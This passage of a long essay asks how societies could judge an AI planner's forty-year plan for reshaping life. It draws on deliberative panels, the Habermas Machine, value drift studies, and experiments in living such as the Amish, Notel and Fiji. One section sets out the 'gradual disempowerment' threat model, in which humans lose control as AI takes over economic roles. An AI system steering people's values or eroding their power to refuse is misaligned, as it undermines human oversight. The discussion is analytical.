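Recent exercises on AI have been larger. Most use *deliberative polling*, in which a sample of the public reads balanced material, talks in small groups, questions experts and answers a survey. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes one from November 2025, with 503 people in the United States and India and six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. Participants favoured using AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if a person had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, lists the findings without naming a product that Meta changed because of them. Cohere's chief AI officer said the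 results underscored the importance of work the company was already doing.

A month earlier, the same laboratory had asked Americans about Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Control groups are useful because opinions about AI can change within a month for reasons unrelated to any discussion. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) also ran a forum with Meta on AI glasses. It included questions about ten years from now, but these still concerned a familiar object in a mostly familiar world.

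### Knowing more and judging better

People learn from deliberation. In the 2008 forum, the average score on six factual questions rose from 4 to 5.3, and panellists became much better at telling what they knew from what they were guessing. They also came across more considerations than they would have thought of alone, since each group heard the concerns of five others. They left more inclined to believe that other people would not take advantage of them, which is some evidence of better mutual understanding.

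None of this shows that the panellists judged enhancement correctly. Researchers have no answer key for whether life with a communication implant is good, as they would for a factual question. Hamlett and colleagues looked instead for signs that panellists had merely followed the majority, and found none. About 90 per cent said that their group's report accurately reflected their own preferences. This suggests that few were hiding their disagreement, but discussion could still have led a group to a sincere but mistaken view.

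A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows why pooling opinions may not help. Suppose there is a right answer about the forty-year plan, and each of 15 panellists independently has a 0.6 chance of finding it. The majority then has about a 0.79 chance of being right. But if each panellist has only a 0.4 chance, perhaps because the plan sounds more disgusting than it is, the majority's chance falls to about 0.21. Panellists who have all read the same briefing also aren't independent, because they may share its errors.

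### Who frames the question, and who listens

Whoever organizes a panel influences its conclusions. A British juror could answer yes to the question about embryos because of a single rare disease, and a newspaper could then report that she supported embryo editing. Powell, Colin and colleagues point out in *Imagining Ordinary Citizens?* (2010) that the organizers of the 2008 forum compiled the background document and chose the experts, all five of whom were academics. The organizers also excluded members of advocacy groups that had taken a position on the technology, and so lost people who might have challenged the experts. Hamlett and colleagues reply that the panellists had considerable control over which issues to raise, and that an outside committee, which had two members, checked the document for balance. In Denmark the panel has more control, because its questions determine which experts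 the Board invites.

A small panel can also leave out a minority entirely. If 5 per cent of a population would find shared memory unbearable, a random panel of 15 has a 46 per cent chance (0.95¹⁵) of including none of them. For a panel of 74, the chance is about 2 per cent. Defenders of consensus conferences can reply that a panel is meant to find good arguments, that an argument needs only one person to raise it, and that a panel shouldn't replace a vote. This is fair as long as nobody presents the panel's conclusion as the will of the people.

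The complaint that panels change nothing is truer of the United States than of Denmark. In 2008 the American organizers presented the reports to policymakers in Washington, but Powell and colleagues found no clear sign that this affected any decision. According to the Wilson Center, Danish conferences in the late 1980s influenced laws that restricted genetic screening by employers and insurers and banned irradiating any food except dry spices. A panel's criticism of engineering animals to suit factory farms also led the biotechnology company Novo Nordisk to re-evaluate its research strategy. The Wilson Center was arguing for more technology assessment in the United States, so it had reason to pick successes. But the difference makes sense, since the Danish Board worked for parliament and the American forum was largely a research project.

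### The Habermas Machine

A human facilitator can manage only a small group. In 2024 Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator that might handle much larger ones. They called it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher whose ideas about discussion between equals also influenced the consensus conference. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes the design. Participants give their opinions on a question, and one language model drafts statements that the group might accept. A second model predicts how far people would endorse each draft. Participants criticize the result, and the system revises it. A modest majority of participants, just over 56 per cent, preferred its statements to those by human mediators, a comparison that *Habermolt* (2026) specifies. The system's statements also took account of dissenters' views.

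The test showed that AI can find statements that people with different views will accept, but on a hard question those statements may not be much use. Everyone on a panel might endorse the statement that closeness and privacy both matter and that any new household should respect both, and still not know whether to approve the forty-year plan. Like other systems that maximize a proxy, a system that searches for endorsement can score well without being useful, in this case by producing vague statements.

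Later work has raised related doubts. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's objection that Habermas never thought discussion should aim at consensus, and Palomo Hernández's objection that the choice of what to optimize already contains a view of what deliberation is for. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up on fairness and scale, limits the mediator's job to helping participants understand one another and leaves other vital parts of deliberation to human moderators or separate AI systems. Pol.is, an alternative, asks people to vote on one another's statements and maps the groups that form. Seeing that a panel had split over children's memories would probably teach reviewers more than a sentence that hid the split.

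*Habermolt* identifies another limit, which is that people still have to read, write and come back, however fast the mediator works. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. But digital twins have predicted people's answers to new questions poorly, so a representative might argue confidently for an opinion about shared memory that the person it represents had never formed.

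### When the planner gives evidence

A Danish panel can hear from experts who disagree. When two toxicologists give different answers, panel members who can't follow the chemistry still learn that the point is disputed, and they can ask each expert why. A panel on the forty-year plan would depend on a single source, the system that designed the plan, which would know more than everyone else in the room. Other experts might be unable to tell whether its summary had left out what mattered most.

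Even an honest planner can change a panel's vote through its choice of words. Suppose it predicts that 12 of 15 panellists will approve the plan if it calls the new groups "households", but only six will if it calls them "communes", and both words are accurate. The panel should ask for this kind of forecast before it votes, because if one word can change the result, the panel has not made up its mind.

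The panel also needs witnesses whom the planner did not pick. It could hear from former members of large communes and from people who refused a treatment their friends accepted. It could also ask a separate AI system to argue against the plan, but that system would need to be actually independent of the planner. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, by Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), makes a similar point about the evaluators whom AI companies have promised to admit. Landemore and Tang argue that the evaluators' verdict will not reassure a rival if the companies hire them and define the risk thresholds. They want a citizens' assembly independent of both the companies and national governments.

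The Danish rule that experts may correct only facts would be harder to apply. Suppose the panel writes that residents are not free to leave their household. The planner replies that the gates are always open and that 2 per cent of residents leave each year. When questioned, it adds that anyone who leaves loses access to what the others remember of her children. The planner can have those facts included in the report, but the panel should decide whether to keep its sentence.

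## Changing the world slowly enough for values to keep pace

A panel that votes on the whole forty-year plan has to judge the final year before anyone has lived through the first. The panel could instead vote on only the first year's changes. People would make those changes, live with them, and then decide whether to take the next step. They would approve a step only if they could understand it from what they had already experienced, so nobody living in a household of three would have to judge a household of three hundred. This is similar to a chain of delegates, except that people would actually make the choices instead of the planner predicting them.

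### Working towards a value

The proposal works only if people's values change along with their world and remain their own. The best account of how this could happen is in Callard (2018), *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of a book about *aspiration*, her term for working to acquire a value that one only partly grasps. A man might join a choir because he likes the company and suspects that the others hear something in the music that he doesn't. He practises dull exercises and tries to get phrases right without fully knowing what right would be. Callard calls a reason like his *proleptic*. He understands part of it now and will understand the rest only once he has come to love the music.

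Callard adapts a puzzle about such changes from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the new value follows from the man's old ones, he is only working out what he already cared about. If it doesn't follow, it seems to be something that happened to him, like an ulcer. Callard answers that the man looks up to the person he is trying to become, and that his present efforts succeed or fail by that person's values.

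Callard also argues that deciding one ought to value something is different from valuing it. Excellent arguments might convince a reviewer that she ought to care more about closeness without making her care more. Slow change would give her years to try to do so. She could eat with her neighbours every week, later share a single memory with her sister, and gradually learn what other people value in closeness. Callard accepts that parents and teachers help with such changes, as long as they assist the person's own efforts and don't replace them. A planner could help in the same way, but a treatment that made the reviewer love closeness overnight would not count as this kind of help.

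Aspiration explains how a new value can be a person's own, but not whether the value is good. Someone can work for years to become a ruthless gangster and succeed by a gangster's standards. People also change a great deal without trying. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that ordinary experiences can add up over a long time to a change as deep as the ones Paul describes, and that people undergo many such changes without choosing them. For example, a resident might slowly stop noticing that her neighbours know her secrets, without ever aspiring to that change.

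Slow change need not be conservative. In *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*, kh wants people to keep growing more capable for a very long time, and thinks a world filled with happy people of today's kind would be much worse. But kh wants this growth to happen from inside human life, and for a long time would allow an AI system to be more capable than an individual person only if it was a smarter version of some particular human. Approving the forty-year plan one year at a time would not meet that condition.

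Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, believes that human minds are the source of truth about what makes people suffer or flourish, so we must keep checking change against what people actually think and feel. She calls this *ecological validity*, after the idea in biology that a model can be consistent and still fail to describe the real system. Her example of a good future is *Star Trek*, where working out the implications of a technology takes far longer than developing it. For a bad future, she points to the Borg, a collective intelligence from the same series that absorbs people against their will and ignores their terror because they will want to be Borg once it has rewritten them.

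Elmore doesn't accept approval that people give afterwards. But under slow change, the minds that judge each step change too. If the Borg took forty years to assimilate each person and asked permission every year, it would be more considerate, but people might still end up assimilated.

### Gandhi and the pills

In Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, because he doesn't want people to die. Then he is offered the same sum to take a pill that would make him 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he could save lives by giving the money to charity. He might be willing to take five of these pills and stop, confident that a man with 95 per cent of his pacifism would still act like a pacifist.

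But the man who decides whether to take the sixth pill has only 95 per cent of Gandhi's pacifism, and he is as comfortable with falling to 90 per cent as Gandhi was with falling to 95. If every version feels the same way, the last one rampages through Delhi. A series of changes can therefore end badly even if the person making each one understands and approves of it.

Alexander concludes that a slope is slippery when a policy affects people's willingness or ability to oppose later ones. The forty-year plan could affect both. People who have shared a few memories may mind the loss of privacy less, and anyone who still minds will find it hard to organize opposition in secret, because her household will remember the planning too.

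If each of forty yearly steps keeps 95 per cent of what people cared about, the share left at the end is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13.

More than half is gone by year fourteen. To have 90 per cent left at the end, people could lose no more than about 0.26 per cent a year, which is probably too little for anyone to notice. Going more slowly doesn't help by itself, since eighty steps that each lose half as much also leave about 13 per cent. The extra time helps only if people use it to look back and recover some of what they have lost, or to stop.

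| What people do each year | Share left after forty years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| Recover half of that year's loss | 36% |
| Recover a tenth of everything lost since the start | 69% |
| Recover half of everything lost since the start | 95% |
| Refuse any step that would leave less than 75% | 77% |

A small correction towards the original values does more good than a large one towards last year's. These calculations are crude, because they treat caring as a quantity that shrinks evenly, when people might lose their interest in gardening and keep their hatred of cruelty. They also assume that people want the lost values back, but the Gandhi with 95 per cent of his pacifism thinks the original was self-righteous. A society that restored its original values every year would also learn very little, and merchants of 1700 who did so would have kept their slaves.

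The last row of the table is what Alexander calls a *Schelling fence*, a more or less arbitrary line that people commit in advance to defend. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if Gandhi takes a sixth. The friend is useful because he hasn't taken any pills. Under the forty-year plan, people could fix limits at the start, such as a right to keep any memory private and a right to leave. But if everyone takes every step, nobody is left who, like the friend, hasn't changed. An honest planner could enforce the limits, but the residents of year thirty would then live under rules they might have good reason to change.

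Not every exception to a rule starts a slippery slope. Alexander points out that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without trouble, perhaps because this exception to free speech itself became a limit that people hold to.

A planner with reliable forecasts can tell Gandhi before the first pill that he will go on to take them all, so he should refuse it unless he can bind himself to stop partway. Likewise, if reviewers learn that forty free choices will lead to households of three hundred, they have to ask in year zero whether those households would be good.

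### Judging by a standard that moves

People who review each step may also change their standards without noticing. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, that share fell from 50 to 6 per cent about a third of the way through, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not.

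The effect persisted when the researchers told students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked students to be consistent and offered $10 to each of the five most consistent. It was about the same size whether blue dots became rare gradually or suddenly, so slowing the change did not protect the students' judgement.

In the last study, 84 students acted as an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent, the students became more likely to reject ambiguous ones, such as giving people a plant that causes itching and telling them it relieves itching. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports a similar but small effect on what people count as mental illness. Under the forty-year plan, people who keep important secrets might become rare, and others might then start to see a closed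 bedroom door as secretive.

Feedback can reverse the effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online and analysed the answers of 51 people. Without feedback, participants called more dots blue as blue became rare. When the computer told them after each answer whether they were right, they called fewer dots blue. The computer could do this only because the researchers had decided in advance which dots were blue, and nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for judging how much privacy people need.

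Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied how people's standard for normal weather shifts over years. They counted how many of 2.18 billion tweets, posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, were about the weather in each county and week. They then compared each week's temperature with the 1981–1990 average for the same place and week. People commented more on unusual temperatures, but where it had been unusually cold at that time of year for more than five years running, they no longer found the cold remarkable. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years before.

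The researchers also measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather, and extreme temperatures still made it worse after five to ten years. Unlike the dialysis patients, who had adapted, these people had stopped remarking on something that still bothered them. Twitter users are not typical Americans, and someone who has stopped tweeting about the cold might still say, if asked, that winters used to be milder. But the result suggests that complaints are a poor way to monitor a slow plan.

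Suppose people lose, each year, 5 per cent of what remains of the things they cared about at the start, and they always compare the present with five years earlier. The loss they see is always 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. It looks no worse in year forty than in year five, though by then they have lost 87 per cent. A planner could keep an accurate record of year zero and show it to them, but it might have little effect on them.

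### Drift or learning

The 13 per cent figure treats every change as a loss. Some of that change would be *value drift*, a change in what people care about that their earlier selves did not choose and might reject. Some might be moral learning, in which people come to see something that mattered all along. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes a change that can look like either. Western societies pay growing attention to bullying, prejudice and trauma. Some people see this as concern for harms that societies used to tolerate, and others see it as a sign that people have become fragile.

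Imagine two residents in year fifteen, Anna and Ruth, who no longer mind that their neighbours can remember their quarrels. Anna can explain that she used to fear people would use her weaknesses against her, and says that in ten years nobody has. Ruth can't remember why she minded. Anna's change looks more like learning than Ruth's does, because Anna still understands her old objection and has a reply that her younger self could have weighed.

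The household could also stop sharing memories for a year. If Ruth's unease returned within weeks, her acceptance probably depended on what was normal around her. The students' idea of blue similarly depended on how common blue dots were, and it narrowed again when the researchers made them more common. Acceptance based on something Ruth had learned would be more likely to last, just as someone who has learned that dogs feel pain goes on believing it however many people kick dogs.

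These tests give evidence but don't settle the matter. Anna may have answered her old fear but forgotten a better objection, such as that people need somewhere to be foolish without being watched, and Ruth may be right even though she can't say why.

### Attachment to things as they are

A reviewer who worries about drift may refuse every step only because she is used to what she has. Bostrom and Ord proposed a check for this in *Reversal Test* (2006). Someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce something should explain why the present amount is best. Very few of the possible amounts are better than the ones on either side, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were among them.

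Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence, but the test also works for household size. A reviewer who thinks that households of ten and everyone living alone would both be worse than today's arrangement should explain why today's size is about right. She may have a good explanation. Bostrom and Ord accept, for instance, that evolution may have tuned some things well, such as the size of the heart, and that the disadvantages of moving to a better arrangement can outweigh the benefits.

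Bostrom and Ord also offer a *double reversal test*, in which a poison in the water slightly damages everyone's brain, and a permanent therapy raises intelligence just enough to make up for it. Years later the poison disappears. Almost nobody would want to damage people's brains again to keep intelligence where it was, so it seems the therapy would have been worth having without the poison. The same test could be applied to a poison that made people lonelier and a little shared memory that made up for it. Bostrom and Ord doubt that getting used to the therapy would matter much in their example, but after years of shared memory, people might want to keep it only because they had got used to it.

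Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the test is weaker for very large changes, because a wide range of possibilities is more likely to include an amount that really is best. It is therefore less useful for the whole forty-year plan than for a single year of it. Some parts of the plan also have no obvious opposite. For example, people share no memories now, so they cannot share fewer. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than its inventors thought, and that they overlooked one way of passing it.

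Using the test at every step would also be risky. A Schelling fence is arbitrary by design, so a resident who defended one could never show that it was in the best possible place. Her only argument would be that people would keep going without some line, and the test might make this good reason look like prejudice.

### A century in ten years

All this assumes that people have a year for each step. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. People would walk on the moon in 1929. The first test of an atomic bomb would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would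 last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour limit would have led to a much riskier course.

If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen sooner. But people can't think or learn ten times faster, so if technology advanced ten times faster, the effect would be as if it had kept its usual pace and everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim faster progress would be worse overall. They expect AI advisers to help, but think human brains and institutions' schedules would still limit how quickly people could make good decisions.

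At ten times the speed, each yearly step of the forty-year plan would last about five weeks. People could learn how a household shares its kitchen in that time, but they would hardly have time to aspire to anything. One advantage of fast change is that people notice it. Someone who judged such a decade by what was normal five years earlier would be looking back across fifty years of progress at the ordinary speed.

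### Losing influence a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that slow change would not remove the danger. In its account, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. As AI takes over the work, people lose income to spend and strikes lose their force. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes them richer still. People might eventually lose the ability to affect what happens to them, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

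The proposal to go slowly relies on people being able to refuse the next step, but they could lose that ability before they wanted to use it, without anyone voting to give it up. People might become richer every year while their share of economic power shrank, so each step could look like an improvement. They might still hold the January vote in year thirty, but companies and officials would no longer need to respect the result.

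Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. In real societies, people interpret events, organize and fight back, so Jedlička expects reversals and sudden breaks, some of which people may cause merely by expecting advanced AI. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but resistance could still fail. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and they expect it to be difficult because people defending their economic position would need help from states and cultures that the same pressures are changing.

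### Who has to wait

A woman can take ten years to decide about shared memory without making anyone else wait, but a society that goes slowly holds back all its members who would like to go faster. For the world to develop AI slowly, every company and state that could move faster would have to hold back, and each would fear that the others wouldn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to firms that don't. Similarly, a country that spent three years on each step of the plan could fall behind a neighbour that spent one, and might then copy the neighbour without deciding for itself.

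Delay also means that more people would die, because the plan would abolish ageing. Suppose that 500,000 people a year die of old age in the country concerned, and the treatment that prevents these deaths comes in the tenth step. Taking three years over each step instead of one would delay the treatment from year ten to year thirty, and another ten million people would die. A reviewer who wants more time to think about shared memory should be able to say why that time justifies those deaths.

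She may not have to, because the steps need not all take the same time or come in the planner's order. People already know much about what it is like to be ill or to lose a parent, but very little about remembering a stranger's childhood. They could ask the planner whether the treatment for ageing works without the rest of the plan. If it does, they could start it this year and take a decade over each step towards shared memory, perhaps after a few volunteers had tried that step.

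## Trying new arrangements on a small scale first

If a few volunteers shared memories first, everyone else could keep their old way of life and see how the volunteers got on. Reviewers of the forty-year plan could then hear from people who had lived both ways, and from friends and relatives who had known them before and could say how they had changed. The reviewers have had no such witnesses so far. We wouldn't need the trial to find out what would happen, since we have assumed that the planner's forecasts are accurate.

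### What a trial can prove, and to whom

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill called for "experiments in living" because he thought people could learn the worth of different ways of life by trying them. Anderson's *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991) interprets these experiments as tests of theories about what is good, with Mill's own life as the main example. His father educated him according to Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, this education took a toll, and at 20 Mill fell into a long depression. He recovered partly by reading poetry, and decided that Bentham had overlooked the higher kinds of good, such as beauty and dignity. On Anderson's reading, Bentham's theory failed because it could not explain Mill's experience of living by it.

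Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, is struck by how much this test relies on first-person experience. Mill knew that he had been miserable and what had helped, but his readers have only his word for it, and another boy might have thrived on the same education.

Mill worried that the pressure to fit in made people mediocre. In *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living*, Muldoon (2015) argues that a political culture is justified by people's ability to reject the consensus and try alternatives, so an experiment need not prove to everyone that one way of life is best. This argument supports letting some people form households of three hundred and, equally, letting others refuse.

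Karl Popper favoured "piecemeal social engineering", in which governments make small changes and learn from the results. Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* contrasts this with redesigning a whole society from a blueprint. A city that makes one bus route free, for example, can count the passengers to see whether more people ride. But a trial can show officials a mistake only if they already know what would count as one. People who try sharing their memories may disagree about whether losing their privacy was a mistake.

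In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a framework in which people could found communities with almost any rules, as long as everyone was free to leave. Members would judge a community by deciding whether to stay. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he thought it enormously unlikely that anyone could design the ideal society in advance. Econlib's *Subversive Innovation* describes the framework as a process of discovery, sped up by communities competing for members. If members stay in a commune, that is some evidence that it suits them, but no evidence that it would suit anyone else.

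Even that evidence is weak if people stay for other reasons. Thousand Nations' *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009) points out that moving is costly, that communities affect their neighbours, and that a community might withhold information from its members.

### How the Amish decide about technology

The Amish, a group of Christian communities in North America, have tested new technologies for about a century. In The Star's *What we can learn from the Amish about life without a mobile phone* (2025), the historian Steven Nolt explains that any member of a church district can propose a new technology. After a trial, the community votes, and the bishop can veto the result. Donald Kraybill, another scholar of the Amish, told Illinois Public Media about a less formal process in which people start using a device and leaders later decide whether it is acceptable.

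Trials have no standard length, and people can use a device while its place in the community is still in dispute. The MIT Press Reader's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes the "black-box phone", a landline telephone with an attachment that connects it to the mobile network. A business owner called Joe said it had caused much debate in his settlement.

The Amish consider a device harmful if it weakens the community. According to Peaceful Societies, one minister told a researcher that his church asks how an invention will "affect us as a people, as a community, as a church". Amish America's *Do Amish use technology?* adds that members distrust devices that bring in worldly values or make people rely less on their neighbours. They rejected car ownership because cars separate believers from one another. For example, a family with a car can drive to a shop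 instead of borrowing eggs next door.

The Amish also learn from other people's trials. "The Amish use us as an experiment," the social researcher Jameson Wetmore says in an interview that UnHerd quotes. They can see what cars have done to the towns around them without buying cars themselves.

This works because the Amish agree beforehand on what they want to protect, and using a borrowed car for a few months is unlikely to change that. Their method would be much less reliable for a device that made its users care less about their neighbours, since the people voting after the trial might no longer mind the harm. Kraybill says the 40 Amish affiliations often reach different conclusions even when they share an aim.

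### Television reaches a Canadian valley

In 1973 the psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams heard about a town in British Columbia that was about to get television. Her team called it Notel and compared it with Unitel, which received one Canadian channel, and Multitel, which also received three American ones. They studied all three towns just before Notel's first broadcasts and again two years later. Williams reported the results in *Telecommunications in Transcultural Perspective*, a collection edited by Steinbring and Granzberg (1980).

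By the second visit, the typical resident of Notel watched 25 hours of television a week. Children had become more aggressive in the playground, physically and verbally. They also no longer outscored children in the other towns on a test of thinking up uses for objects such as a newspaper. Children who were learning to read when television arrived read less well than earlier pupils of the same age, but those who could already read did not fall behind. Vocabulary scores did not change.

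The team also asked people which local activities they had taken part in over the past year, including hockey and funerals. The table gives the average number of activities for the 481 people who answered both times.

| Town | 1973 | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Notel | 65.3 | 50.2 |
| Unitel | 50.1 | 46.6 |
| Multitel | 44.7 | 41.2 |

Participation fell by 23 per cent in Notel, compared with 7 or 8 per cent in the other towns. The drop was largest in sport, and older people in particular went out less. Notel was only one town, so something else may have contributed, but comparison with the other towns makes it unlikely that the recession of those years explains the whole difference.

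Residents had petitioned for television, and many already had sets waiting, according to McMillen's comic about the study, *The Town Without Television, Part 1*. Williams's figures don't show whether they regretted getting it, and a man who gave up curling to watch films may have been very happy with the change.

Steinbring and Granzberg also include a study in which Norma Forbes and Walter Lonner interviewed 87 adults in rural Alaska about television. Four of the nine villages they studied had it. Among people still waiting for it, 27 per cent expected sex or bad language to be a problem, while 56 per cent of those who had it said this was a problem. Overall, about 90 per cent called television enjoyable and 75 per cent called it bad. Of the people without television, 56 per cent thought it was powerful, compared with 28 per cent of those with it.

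Perhaps television was less powerful than people had feared, or perhaps it had changed them in ways they didn't notice, as it may have done in Notel. We can't tell which from interviews alone, and we would have the same problem if residents of a town that tried the forty-year plan said that nothing much had changed.

### Thinner bodies and braver girls in Fiji

Television reached the Nadroga area of Fiji in 1995. Anne Becker's team surveyed 63 schoolgirls there within a month, and another 65 girls three years later. The share with worrying scores on a questionnaire about eating rose from 13 to 29 per cent, and the share who said they made themselves vomit to control their weight rose from zero to 11 per cent. The samples were small, and Fiji was also changing in other ways as wages replaced subsistence farming, so television may not have been the only cause.

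Fijians had traditionally admired large bodies, and hosts urged guests to eat so that they would become fat. In *Television, Disordered Eating, and Young Women in Fiji*, Becker reports interviews with 30 of the girls from 1998. Many praised television, though one called it bad because dieting made girls ill. Several wanted to be slim so that they could become flight attendants. Another admired Xena, the heroine of an American fantasy series, and told her brothers that Xena proved girls were as good as boys.

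The girls' dieting and defiance might both have looked like damage by the standards of 1994 and like progress by the girls' new standards. Many outsiders would regret the dieting and welcome the defiance, but they would need standards of their own to judge the two differently.

Refusing television may not have fully protected a girl. A later survey, *Social network media exposure and adolescent eating pathology in Fiji* (2011), found that eating problems were associated with how much media a girl's friends used, regardless of her own use. Likewise, someone who joined a household of three hundred but kept her memories private might still pick up the habits of people who shared theirs.

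### A thousand dollars a month

From 2020 to 2023, the American non-profit OpenResearch tested a guaranteed income on 3,000 people with low incomes in Texas and Illinois. It chose 1,000 of them at random to receive $1,000 a month with no conditions, while the other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. People who got the larger sum worked between one and two hours a week less than the others and spent more time on leisure. They reported less stress in the first year, but that difference had disappeared by the second.

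People who think paid work is good in itself will see the lost hours of work as a harm, while others will see them as a benefit of the payments. The trial measured the hours well, but it could not settle this disagreement. It also couldn't show how people would behave if the payments were permanent, or what would happen to rents and wages if everyone received them, because the recipients knew the payments would end and lived among people who got nothing.

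### When one person's gain is a neighbour's loss

In 2007 the French government began paying private agencies to help unemployed graduates find work. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports a test of the programme in 235 areas, using two random draws. The first set the share of each area's eligible job seekers who would be offered help, from none to all, and the second selected which job seekers would receive the offer.

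J-PAL's *Job placement and displacement* gives the results. After eight months, people who had been offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than neighbours who had not. But those neighbours were 2.1 points less likely to have one than similar people in areas without the programme. People offered help were therefore only

2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4 points

better off than if the programme had never come to their area, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the most competitive job markets, the neighbours' loss was 7.7 points. After a year, even the advantage over the neighbours had gone.

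Researchers studying a single area would have found the 2.5 points and judged the programme a success. A trial of shared memory could mislead reviewers in the same way. Employers might prefer workers who share their memories because those workers cannot hide their mistakes, so the first town to try it might prosper by taking jobs from other towns. That advantage would disappear if every town did it.

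Volunteers may also differ from everyone else. In France only 35 per cent of those offered help enrolled, and they were more likely than the rest to be out of work. Suppose that one person in twenty would volunteer for the forty-year plan, and that 90 per cent of these volunteers would be glad they had, but only 40 per cent of everyone else would be. A town of volunteers would report 90 per cent approval. If the whole country adopted the plan, the figure would be

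0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 42.5 per cent.

The planner could forecast both figures and warn reviewers about the gap between them, but it could not offer testimony from anyone who had lived in a country where everyone shared memories.

### A trial of the forty-year plan in one town

Suppose 6,000 adults volunteer for a new town with room for 3,000. The organizers draw lots, and the 3,000 who miss out stay where they are as a comparison group. Using an existing town would be simpler, but even if 80 per cent of its people voted for the trial, the other 20 per cent would be included without their consent.

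Each resident should consent separately to the large household, to sharing memories and to the treatment for ageing, because someone may want one without the others. Sharing memories needs other people's consent too. If a woman shares her memory of a quarrel with her sister, the whole household learns something about the sister, who never volunteered. A strict rule would require the sister's permission first.

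Residents must be able to leave in practice, so the organizers could keep a home and some money for each of them outside the town. Someone from outside could also interview residents privately once a year about whether they wanted to leave. Residents would have to keep those interviews out of the shared memories, or everyone in the household would know who was thinking of leaving. Even with these protections, someone who leaves cannot take back memories that other people already have.

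The hardest choice is whether children born in the town should take part. The evidence from Notel suggests that a new technology can do the most harm to people who are still learning, so a trial with only adults might miss the worst effects. But children cannot consent, and a child who grows up sharing memories may never be able to learn what having a private mind is like. It would be better not to let children share memories until they are adults, and to accept that the trial will not show what growing up with shared memory is like.

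Outside judges should decide whether the trial continues. They would visit often but take none of the treatments, and new judges would replace them every few years, before they got used to what they saw. Before moving in, each volunteer would write down what she would count as a failure and give the judges a copy.

The judges also need a stopping rule that they cannot easily relax later. They might admit no new residents and allow no further steps if more than 5 per cent of residents left in a year, if a household had stopped anyone from leaving, or if most residents had lost something they had said beforehand they would refuse to give up. They should count the people who leave as well as those who stay. If 700 of 1,000 residents are content and 200 of the others leave, the share of remaining residents who are content rises from 70 to 87.5 per cent, although nobody has become happier.

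### What one town cannot try

Stopping the trial would not undo it. Residents could move back into small households within a month, but they might never forget what they had learned about one another. Popper's method depends on correcting mistakes, so it is better suited to testing changes in living arrangements, which can be reversed, than changes in what people know about one another, which may be permanent.

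Some parts of the plan would also take too long to test. After forty years, a resident who arrived at thirty could report that having a young body at seventy is pleasant, but she would not know whether life becomes tedious at three hundred. Reviewers would have to wait centuries to find out, and they would have to judge whether the answer was worth the delay.

Other effects appear only when everyone takes part. Young people who found all the good jobs taken in one ageless town could move away, but in an ageless country the same people might run the courts and companies for centuries. A trial town would also depend on the unchanged world around it, much as the Amish learn from neighbours who own cars. If the town tried sharing memories, its residents could still read novels by people with private thoughts, and those who left could go back to friends who had never shared a memory. The national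 plan would eventually remove all of this, including the outsiders who could judge the results.

### Witnesses who come back out

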